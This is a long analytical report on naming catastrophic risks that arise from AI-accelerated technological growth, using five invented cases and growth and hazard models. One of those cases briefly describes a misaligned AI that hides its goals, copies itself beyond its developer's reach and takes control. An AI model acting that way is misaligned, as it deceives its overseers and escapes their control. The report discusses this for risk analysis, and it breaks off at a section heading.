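# Naming catastrophic risks that come from AI-driven technological growth rather than from AI itself

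## Which risks are meant, and why they lack a settled name

Most writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and catastrophe concerns harm that AI systems, or people using them, would do. AI might also create danger less directly, by speeding up research and industry so much that people acquire dangerous technologies, or go through political upheavals, faster than they can manage them. This could lead to a disaster that would not have happened without AI, even though no AI system did the harm and nobody used one to do it. One example would be a war fought with a weapon developed in AI-run laboratories.

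Writers disagree about whether catastrophic risks from AI-driven technological growth count as "AI risk", and they share no other name for them. The lack of a name matters in practice because people tend to judge the danger of AI by its best-known form. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He considers whether a system "goes rogue" secondary. He says that many people find a rogue system implausible and so mistakenly dismiss the existential risk altogether.

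### The basic terms

An existential risk (often "x-risk") is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) describes an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Because the loss must be permanent, the definition excludes a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. Either would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover. Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes too early. As Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only in the heat death of the universe.

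Catastrophic risk is the wider class because it also includes disasters that kill very many people but from which humanity could recover. There is no agreed minimum for how large such a disaster must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes of extinction, reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population. At today's population, the second threshold requires about eighty times as many deaths as the first.

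Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives a rough historical definition like this one, then a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI qualifies if it could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives the transition. It also qualifies if it could do most of the jobs people now do for pay, or if the technology driving the transition is itself built around AI, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky contrasts AI that speeds research on another technology with technology that has AI at its centre. Naming the risks involves nearly the same contrast, though he was sorting technologies and left risks for another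 post. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser) reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, replaced the historical comparison with a growth rate, defining transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by roughly 20–30% a year.

An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI capability once AI does much of the work of improving AI. AISafety.info, an introductory site, credits the phrase to I. J. Good, who pictured AI smart enough to create smarter AI, with the process repeating until it reaches superintelligence. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

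Explosive technological growth means invention and production advancing many times faster than today, outside AI as well as within it. The usual illustration is a century of progress in a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, divides this growth into a "technology explosion", in which the rate of invention rises, and an "industrial explosion", in which robots, factories and power plants multiply without being limited by human labour. An intelligence explosion would be one route to such growth, but there are others. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe a model in which technology does not improve, yet growth exceeds 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough and the economy keeps investing in more of them.

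That 30% is the threshold that writers on the economics of AI generally use. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth explosive when gross world product, the combined output of all economies, rises by more than 30% in a year. For comparison, the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years; at 30%, as Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, it would double every two or three. Erdil and Besiroglu tighten the definition so that recovery from a disaster cannot pass for a boom. With Y(t) for output in year t, growth is explosive only if

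Y(t) > 1.3 × Y(s) for every earlier year s.

Suppose a war halves world output and output grows 40% the next year. Output is then 70% of its old peak, so the year does not qualify. The figure is still in use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) models an intelligence-explosion scenario in which growth reaches 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

Whether the world will ever cross the threshold is very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warn against putting much confidence in that number. Davidson finds it "plausible but far from certain". The experts in the main survey he consulted each thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average below 5% a year to 2100, although the survey included no information about advanced AI as a possible cause of faster growth.

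The two yardsticks, 30% growth a year and a century of progress in a decade, roughly agree. A hundred years of growth at 3% multiplies output about nineteenfold, and growth at 30% does the same in a little over eleven years. But the first measures output and the second measures technological progress, and an invention can be dangerous long before it shows up in output statistics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* holds that faster invention alone would be enough to raise most of the problems it describes. The 30% threshold is convenient for forecasters, but a terrible new weapon could also arrive in a world growing at 6%.

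### Five cases

Five invented cases cover most of what people have in mind when they connect AI with catastrophe.

In a takeover scenario, a company trains an AI system that ends up misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. The system hides this, copies itself beyond the company's reach and takes control from humanity.

In one scenario, a small group uses an AI model to design a pathogen that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects, which the group could not have done alone. The group then makes the pathogen and releases it.

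In one scenario, AI drives a century's worth of progress in physics and chemistry in ten years, and several states acquire a weapon that nobody had conceived of before. They go to war and use it. People aim and fire the weapon, and no AI takes part in the fighting.

One of these risks is war. AI could make one country's economy grow so fast that it is about to overtake a rival's. The rival might then attack while it still can, and the two could destroy each other's cities with nuclear weapons of a type they have owned for decades.

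One of these risks is displacement. Firms and governments hand AI systems routine work, then management, then most decisions, because the systems do these things better and more cheaply. Each system does what its owner wants. After some decades, people can no longer change their society's direction, though nobody seized power from them.

Similar risks to all of these appear in the literature. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses AI takeover, engineered pathogens and new weapons side by side. Its possible new weapons include atomically precise manufacturing, the ability to build objects by placing molecules exactly, and swarms of insect-sized drones. The drones would not fit the new-weapon case as described, since autonomous drones use AI in the fighting. The paper offers two mechanisms for the war case. In what it calls "Thucydides' Trap", a leading power feels pressed to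 fight before a challenger overtakes it. In the other, a state develops a missile defence so good that it could launch a nuclear first strike without fear of retaliation, and its rivals anticipate this. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the GovAI paper, that paper describes a third mechanism, in which the mere prospect that one side will gain a decisive lead in AI could provoke an international conflict.

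The displacement case is closest to the work of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the familiar "decisive" risk, an abrupt event caused by advanced AI, with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Accumulative risk is broader than displacement, but in both cases the catastrophe does not happen at a single moment.

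Not all five risks need explosive growth. Takeover can happen in an economy that looks quite ordinary. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the 2026 paper on economic alignment, mainly expects the economy to grow at 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone. In the new-weapon and war cases, by contrast, the speed of change creates the danger.

### A working label

This report uses "growth-driven risk" as a working label for those two cases. It means catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated technological growth when no AI system carries out the harm and nobody uses one to carry it out. In AI-caused risk, by contrast, an AI system's own behaviour, or people's direct use of it, produces the harm. Takeover and the pathogen are AI-caused in this sense. Displacement fits less neatly, but it is also AI-caused because the systems' everyday operation pushes people aside, even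 though no single system does anything wrong.

The label uses "catastrophic risk" because nuclear war, one of its two central examples, might not count as "existential". ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He cites one estimate of more than five billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, and another team's modelling that predicts less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. Even the higher estimate leaves survivors, and whether they could rebuild is a separate question.

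The pathogen case is close to the new-weapon case, since in both AI contributes to an invention and people do the killing. The difference is that the group in the pathogen case uses a model to work on the very thing it means to release, whereas the states in the new-weapon case inherit the results of a decade in which AI sped up research in general. Some readers will not think this difference is large enough to justify separating the two kinds of risk. The label is provisional, and alternatives may turn out to be better.

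Existing terms are used inconsistently. "AI risk" can mean takeover alone or all five cases. A forum comment headed *AI risk is just a shorthand for "accidental technical AI risk"* traces the phrase back to Muehlhauser's definition, "the risk of AI-caused extinction", which leaves open how directly AI must cause the extinction. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses the term broadly. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* starts from a rapid, AI-driven transformation of society and counts both loss of control to AI and the actions of dangerous groups among the risks. As early as 2020, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* described how hard it can be to explain an interest in existential risk even to people who work in AI, because they take "safety" to mean making today's systems robust.

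The new-weapon and war cases seem to have no settled name. ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey, a likely place to find one, gives three pathways from AI to global catastrophe: people use AI in warfare or AI feeds military escalation; AI speeds up other sciences faster than human understanding and governance can follow; or humanity loses control of a very capable system. The second pathway would cover the new weapon, but it would also cover the pathogen, and the survey gives it no name beyond that description. The war case, in which AI changes the balance of power and then plays no part, doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

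Other lists group the risks differently. According to InfoCom, the GovAI paper groups AI-assisted pandemics with cyberattacks and labour-market upheaval, as results of capabilities that grow faster than society can adapt, and puts international conflict under the concentration of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls all the problems it discusses "grand challenges", a term that also covers the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. These are careful documents, and the people who wrote them would probably have used a standard term if they had known of one.

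A writer who wants to name this class of risks therefore has to explain how faster growth could lead to catastrophe, decide what part AI must play for a case to count, check whether an existing category already fits, and choose a term. The term then has to work in probability estimates (where the same catastrophe can easily be counted twice), in writing for the public, and in laws and company policies.

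## How faster technological growth could lead to catastrophe

A name for these risks should fit how they arise, and people have different explanations of how fast growth could lead to catastrophe. Some believe certain technologies are dangerous whenever they arrive, in which case AI only makes them arrive sooner. Others believe the pace itself is dangerous, because people make bad decisions when they have little time, or because countries are frightened when a rival suddenly outgrows them. Defences may also take time to build, so when new technologies arrive quickly, those we have no defences against pile up.

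These three claims differ in what slower growth would do. If a weapon is dangerous whenever it arrives, slower growth would delay the danger without reducing it. Slower growth would remove a danger that comes from the pace itself. It would also shrink a backlog of missing defences, but so would having more people and laboratories work on defences. All three claims assume that AI could speed up technology a great deal, which needs its own argument.

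### From research effort to a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying the yearly growth in computing power available for running AI models (about 2.5-fold) by the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability (about tenfold). As evidence of the falling cost, they note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and that a better model cost about $0.04 by early 2025.

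They conclude that AI effort is growing some 600 times faster than human effort. That figure is the ratio of their annual percentage growth rates, which are 2,400% (a 25-fold rise) for AI effort and 4% for human effort. The gap is smaller when measured by doubling time. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, a ratio of roughly 80.

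Even fast growth in AI's research effort adds little to the world's total while AI's share is tiny. The argument therefore depends on AI reaching parity, the point at which AI systems together can do about as much research-relevant thinking as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. After parity, AI supplies most of the world's research effort, so the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

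They then ask how much more research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Ten times today's effort would not be enough, because research has diminishing returns. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort than the last (economists call this "fishing out"). Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's work ("stepping on toes"). Using a standard growth model that includes both effects, they calculate that total effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year.

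Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. In it, the largest training runs have already stopped growing for lack of electricity, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which is enough for more than three hundred years of progress at today's rate. In their aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up its own improvement, a possibility they give roughly even odds, and research effort grows 25-fold a year.

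The weakest step in the argument is from more thinking to more technology. Research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and clinical trials, and more thinking does not make patients respond to treatment sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design scarce experiments far better, replace some with simulations, and get much more out of existing data. To allow for the delays that remain, they assume that a century of technological progress in a decade would need ten times as much additional research effort, or about a 10,000-fold increase. Even their conservative scenario exceeds that a thousand times over. They conclude that such progress is more likely than not, though the tenfold allowance is a guess.

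In another reply, they point out that progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That is a fair defence of the headline number, but a century of progress made up mostly of theorems and software might not include a new weapon. The new-weapon case also needs the laboratory sciences to speed up, and the argument is least secure for those fields.

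The inputs date from early 2025. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), which models how fast AI companies should advance, uses a similar figure for computing power. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, compared with the 4.5-fold that MacAskill and Moorhouse give for the largest training runs. Gan also adopts an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed AI would take a year and a half to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. These numbers are assumptions of a scenario and don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

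MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold, total research labour would still grow far faster than it does now. By their measure, it would grow about 24% a year, or roughly ninefold over a decade. That would be a remarkable change, but far smaller than a 600-fold increase. It is therefore much safer to claim that AI will speed up research than that it will deliver a century of technological progress in a decade.

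### Institutions that keep their old timetable

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster technological growth is dangerous because it would be uneven, since nobody knows how to make people think, learn or negotiate ten times faster. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen and only the dates would change. They illustrate the problem by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. In this version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

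The same imbalance would arise if technology advanced at its historical pace while everyone was awake for only 100 minutes a day.

Formal procedures also cause delays. The American regulator held the meeting that led to emergency authorisation of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A month's delay is small at the normal pace of research, but if researchers achieved in one month what now takes ten, the same delay would cover most of a year's worth of new developments.

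The "grand challenges" that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe belong together because they would force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Besides takeover, new weapons, digital minds and space, the list includes ways of concentrating power, ways of locking in values, new competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, abundance, and problems nobody has thought of yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that fast progress would be harder to manage than progress at the usual rate and that people should prepare for it, but they explicitly do not claim that it would be worse. Anyone who cites them for the view that speed raises the total risk of catastrophe therefore needs a further argument.

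### Technologies that are dangerous at any speed

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the usual reference for the view that some technologies are dangerous whenever they arrive. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

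Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and he could not have warned them without revealing it. A ban on nuclear physics would have led thousands of physicists to guess at the reason. A government might eventually have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

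Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore concerns catastrophic risk, and Bostrom formulates a stricter version for existential risk. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all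 confident that it is false.

Bostrom's black balls include technologies that a lone fanatic could use, such as the kitchen-table bomb. They also include military technologies that make war more destructive and favour whoever strikes first, so that governments with ordinary motives end up using them. The new-weapon case is closer to this second kind.

The hypothesis includes no claim about speed or AI. A civilisation that invented more slowly would draw the same black ball later, and would suffer the same catastrophe if its institutions had not changed by then. In that case AI-driven growth only brings the disaster forward, so anyone naming the risk has to decide whether growth counts as its cause. Speed matters because it leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone makes the dangerous discovery, and closing when a protective technology arrives or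 people lose the means to exploit it. In some of his scenarios, a worldwide surveillance system has to be running before anyone makes the discovery. Building such a system, or a safer alternative, takes political work, and if a century of invention happens in ten years, there is a tenth of the usual time to do it.

### When defences queue

To see when speed matters, suppose five dangerous technologies will arrive. Each has a 0.2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe until people build a defence against it, which takes ten years. If one technology arrives every 20 years, each spends ten years undefended, which gives 50 technology-years of exposure. The chance of getting through all 50 without a catastrophe is 0.998 to the power of 50, or about 90.5%, so the total risk is about 9.5%.

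Now let AI speed things up so that one arrives every two years. What happens to the risk depends entirely on the defences.

| Technologies arrive | How people build defences | Exposure (technology-years) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 years | 10 years each | 50 | 9.5% |
| Every 2 years | 10 years each, all in parallel | 50 | 9.5% |
| Every 2 years | 10 years each, one at a time | 130 | 23% |
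| Every 2 years | 1 year each | 5 | 1% |

If defences are built in parallel, a tenfold increase in the pace of technological growth does not change the total risk, but concentrates it into 18 years instead of 90. This would matter a lot to the people alive during those years.

With defences built one at a time, the technologies form a queue. The first waits 10 years for its defence, the next 18, then 26, 34 and 42, which adds up to 130. There is a general formula for this. If n technologies arrive a years apart, and each defence takes d years, with d longer than a, the exposure is

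n × d + (d − a) × n(n − 1)/2.

The second term, the queue, grows roughly with the square of the number of technologies. With ten technologies instead of five, the exposure at the fast pace is 460 technology-years and the total risk is about 60%. At the slow pace, the exposure is 100 technology-years and the risk is about 18%. A period of explosive growth would presumably produce a larger number of dangerous technologies than a normal decade does, and that number could matter more than the interval between them.

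Defences form a queue only when something they need is scarce, such as the small number of laboratories able to test vaccines, or the attention of a few governments that can negotiate only one arms treaty at a time. Otherwise, the defences go ahead in parallel.

In the optimistic case, shown in the bottom row of the table, the defences speed up tenfold along with the technologies, and total risk falls to about a tenth of its level at the slow pace.

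### State risk and transition risk

All the danger in the example builds up over time, at 0.2% a year for each undefended technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner call this state risk and contrast it with transition risk, which comes from developing something new. An arsenal of nuclear missiles poses state risk for as long as it exists, while an experiment that might go catastrophically wrong the first time someone runs it poses transition risk. Gan traces the distinction to a 2014 work by Bostrom and uses the term "step hazard" for the danger of advancing.

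Speed affects state hazard and step hazard differently. Suppose each of the five technologies carried a one-off 2% chance of catastrophe at its first test and no danger afterwards. The total risk would be about 9.6% whether the tests came two years apart or 20. Slowing down would not reduce that risk, although stopping would. Gan makes the same point about advanced AI, arguing that going slower spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

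The war case fits neither description very well. The nuclear weapons in it are decades old, and nobody develops anything that is dangerous in itself. The danger arises because one country's economy grows much faster than its rival's, so the risk depends on the pace of change and on how unequal it is between countries. A slower or more evenly shared boom would remove much of the risk.

### A model in which faster growth is safer

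The optimistic row of the table is an example of a more general result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that, under fairly broad conditions, faster technological growth lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger for a while.

They start with a hazard rate δ, the chance per year of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and the probability of survival is e^(−X). In their simplest model the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology passes through each level once, so one can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

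X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances at level A. Because Ȧ is in the denominator, doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and so halves the risk incurred there. If technology stagnates permanently, the hazard stays constant and above zero, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

This only helps if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough as technology advances. If it doesn't fall fast enough, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speed-up doesn't change its probability. So the simple model gives a reason to speed up only if one already believes that the far future will be safe.

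Their second model supplies a reason to believe it. Society can give up part of its possible consumption in order to be safer. Let x be the share it keeps, so that actual consumption is A × x. The hazard rate is then

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. More advanced technology is more dangerous if nothing else changes, and sacrifice reduces the danger. The condition β > α means that a society could always lower its hazard by spending all the gains from new technology on safety while consuming no less than before. A planner chooses x over time to make people as well off as possible, and may care rather little about the distant future.

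What happens next depends on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. While society is poor, the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rises at a rate of α times the growth rate g. Later, people are rich enough that more consumption adds little to their lives and death would cost them a great deal, so safety becomes worth buying. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls at the rate

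g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1),

and the probability of survival is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner name this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first grows and then shrinks as countries develop. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5, the economy grows at 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and the long-run chance of survival is about 65%. They then suppose that technology leaps ten years ahead. The yearly hazard jumps from 0.1% to about 0.12%, so people living at the time would see the danger rise, but the long-run chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. This small benefit comes from skipping ten years of exposure at today's level of risk, and we can infer little from it about a decade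 in which everything happens at once.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the argument. According to *Summary*, a forum post on his article *High Risk, Low Reward*, Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treated consumption as the source of existential risk, but technology is the likelier source, and without the link to consumption the model gives no strong reason to expect the risk to fall. In the 2024 model, technology enters the hazard rate directly, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection. This change removes the mistake he identified, but the model still assumes that somebody will choose x sensibly.

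The result is weaker for transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a factor Ȧ^ζ to the hazard rate, so the danger depends on how fast technology advances as well as how far it has come. The exponent ζ describes how risks combine when several risky developments run at the same time. If ζ is 1, each development adds its own risk regardless of the others, and speed makes no difference, as with the five first tests above. The economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model assumes this. If ζ is above 1, developments are more dangerous together than in sequence, and faster growth raises the total risk if policy does not respond. If a planner responds well and sacrifices for safety have begun, a brief speed-up raises the total risk only when ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1). This threshold is above 2 for the values of γ that economists generally use.

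That higher threshold depends on an assumption in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which they flag, that one safety effort protects against every development under way at the time. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens works this way, since one system can catch a leak from any number of laboratories, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The second and third rows of the table differ in a similar way. Faster growth adds little risk when one effort covers many dangers, but it adds a lot when each danger needs its own share of some scarce resource, because a backlog forms.

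They also give a case in which faster growth destroys a civilisation that might otherwise have survived. Suppose safety measures improve on a schedule that nobody can speed up, so that the hazard is A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This is a mathematical version of the uneven acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which technology speeds up and institutions do not.

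The latest version of the paper is more guarded. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below it, faster growth brings more consumption without more cumulative risk. But the world could also grow faster than that rate. According to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, and the safest growth rate can then be finite. It is unknown whether growth of 30% a year would exceed it.

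Popular accounts tend to leave out the conditions. The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk. The 2024 paper gives limited support to that claim. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

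### Whether defence speeds up too

A skeptic could argue that growth-driven risk doesn't deserve a name, because AI that speeds up weapons research would also speed up work on vaccines, sensors and how to avoid war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes similar reasoning behind the earlier growth model. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous until safety catches up, but it may be worth it because there are fewer dangerous years.

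The invented example supports this objection more than one might expect. Suppose again that five technologies arrive every two years and people build the defences one at a time. To bring the total risk back down to the original 9.5%, each defence has to take about 4.7 years instead of 10. Although the technologies arrive ten times as fast, the defences need to be built only a little more than twice as fast. If they are built faster than that, the total risk is lower than it was at the slow pace.

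So the optimists need defence to speed up where it is slowest, even if it doesn't keep up fully, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. MacAskill and Moorhouse list computational biology among the fields that AI would accelerate most and drug development among those it would accelerate least. Designing a pathogen draws heavily on computational biology, while getting a treatment to patients requires drug development. It may be easy to double the speed of software that screens synthetic DNA orders but very hard to double the speed of an arms agreement, because treaties and inspections depend on people and official schedules.

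Some dangers may have no technological defence for faster growth to speed up. Bostrom observes that people have spent seventy years looking for a technology that protects against nuclear weapons, and that none may be possible. If a new weapon is like that, a defence will never arrive, and the reassuring last row of the example does not apply. The remaining option is prevention through policing, treaties or secrecy.

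The order of developments matters as well as their speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence (AI that is far more capable than people and does what its makers intend) could solve some of the challenges they describe. But some challenges would arrive before it, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, would be feasible only before the intelligence explosion. In the example, a defence that takes one year is of little use if nobody can start on it until the fifth technology has arrived.

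The same question arises in research on AI safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability, but also means more time spent at each dangerous level. Which effect is larger depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this in terms of risk. In his scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 8% if a laboratory does safety research first and only then develops at the usual pace, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% assumes that the safety research is at least as productive as the plan requires. The catastrophe in his model is loss of human control over AI, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so neither figure applies to new weapons or war. Work on treaties and vaccines involves the same uncertainty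 about productivity, because nobody has measured how much protection a year of it provides.

The optimistic argument also assumes that people will use the defences they can afford. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a sensible planner buys safety as the world gets richer, but they concede that a severe and lasting failure of policy would overturn this result. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that, as long as certain other problems remain unsolved, fear of being conquered can motivate spending on war and dangerous technology, however rich people are. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a model in which firms race to build human-level AI once the market for it is large enough, even though each firm expects to lose by racing. Wealth does not bring safety in that situation because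 no single firm can stop the race by being careful.

Faster progress on defence could itself trigger a war. If a state were building the kind of missile defence that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about, and AI sped up the work, its rivals would have less time to negotiate before they had to decide whether to attack.

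## Deciding what part AI plays in a catastrophe

If a rival attacked to prevent an AI-assisted missile defence, some people would say AI caused the war, and others would say the rival's leaders did. They might disagree even if they agreed on every fact, because people use "cause" in several senses. It helps to describe AI's part in the events before choosing a causal word.

### Four parts AI can play

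AI is the agent of a catastrophe when an AI system chooses or carries out the harmful act, as in the takeover case. It is an instrument when people use it to do the harm, as in the pathogen case, where a group uses a model to design the pathogen it later releases.

AI is an accelerator of invention when it speeds up research in general and people later use something the research produced to do harm, as in the new-weapon case. In the war case, AI is a background condition. It changes the situation in which leaders decide what to do, but it does not supply the weapon or make the decision. The terms "risk factor" and "structural risk" cover background conditions as well as other kinds of contribution.

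AI can play more than one part in the same catastrophe. In the war case, it too speeds up invention, which is partly why one economy grows so fast, but none of the inventions ends up in the warheads. In the displacement case, each AI system is an instrument of the firm or ministry that owns it, though no owner is trying to push humanity aside. The systems are also a background condition for every further decision to hand over control, because a firm whose rivals have automated their management would struggle to compete if it kept human managers.

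The line between instrument and accelerator is the hardest to draw. If a physicist in a weapons programme asks a model to design a trigger, AI is clearly an instrument. If she buys an alloy that an AI-run laboratory developed for aircraft engines, AI is clearly an accelerator. If she asks a model for general simulation software, AI could count as either. The classification depends on how much information about her purpose was available to the system or the company running it.

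### Three questions

Three questions help identify the part AI played in a catastrophe. Did an AI system choose or carry out the harmful act? Would the catastrophe have happened without AI? Would a change to the AI system itself, such as different goals or a refusal to help, have prevented it?

| Case | AI's part | Did an AI system choose or carry out the act? | Would it have happened without AI? | Would a change to the system have prevented it? |
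|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Agent | Yes | No | Yes, different goals |
| Pathogen | Instrument | No, people released it | No, the group lacked the skill | Yes, a refusal |
| New weapon | Accelerator | No | Not then, but perhaps decades later | Probably not, unless it refused ordinary physics |
| War | Background condition | No | Probably not | No |
| Displacement | Instrument and background condition | Partly: systems make the decisions, but no single decision does the harm | No | Doubtful, since each system does what its owner wants |

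All three answers clearly connect the catastrophe to AI only in the takeover case. In the pathogen case, no AI system committed the harmful act, but an AI system's refusal to help would have prevented it. A definition of AI risk based on what AI systems do would exclude this case, while one based on what AI developers can fix would include it. The displacement case is nearly the reverse, because AI systems make the decisions but it is hard to say what their developers should have changed.

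In the new-weapon and war cases, AI made a difference, but no AI system did the harm, and redesigning one would probably not have helped. This is another reason to separate the new weapon from the pathogen. A company can train a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, but not to refuse every request that might one day contribute to a weapon nobody has thought of.

Both answers depend on details. A model's refusal stops the group with the pathogen only if the group cannot get help from another model. If AI-run laboratories had designed the new weapon itself, a refusal might have prevented that war, and AI would have been closer to an instrument.

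An AI company deciding how to train its systems needs to know whether changing them would help prevent a catastrophe. A government considering whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen without AI, which is much harder to establish.

### What "without AI" means

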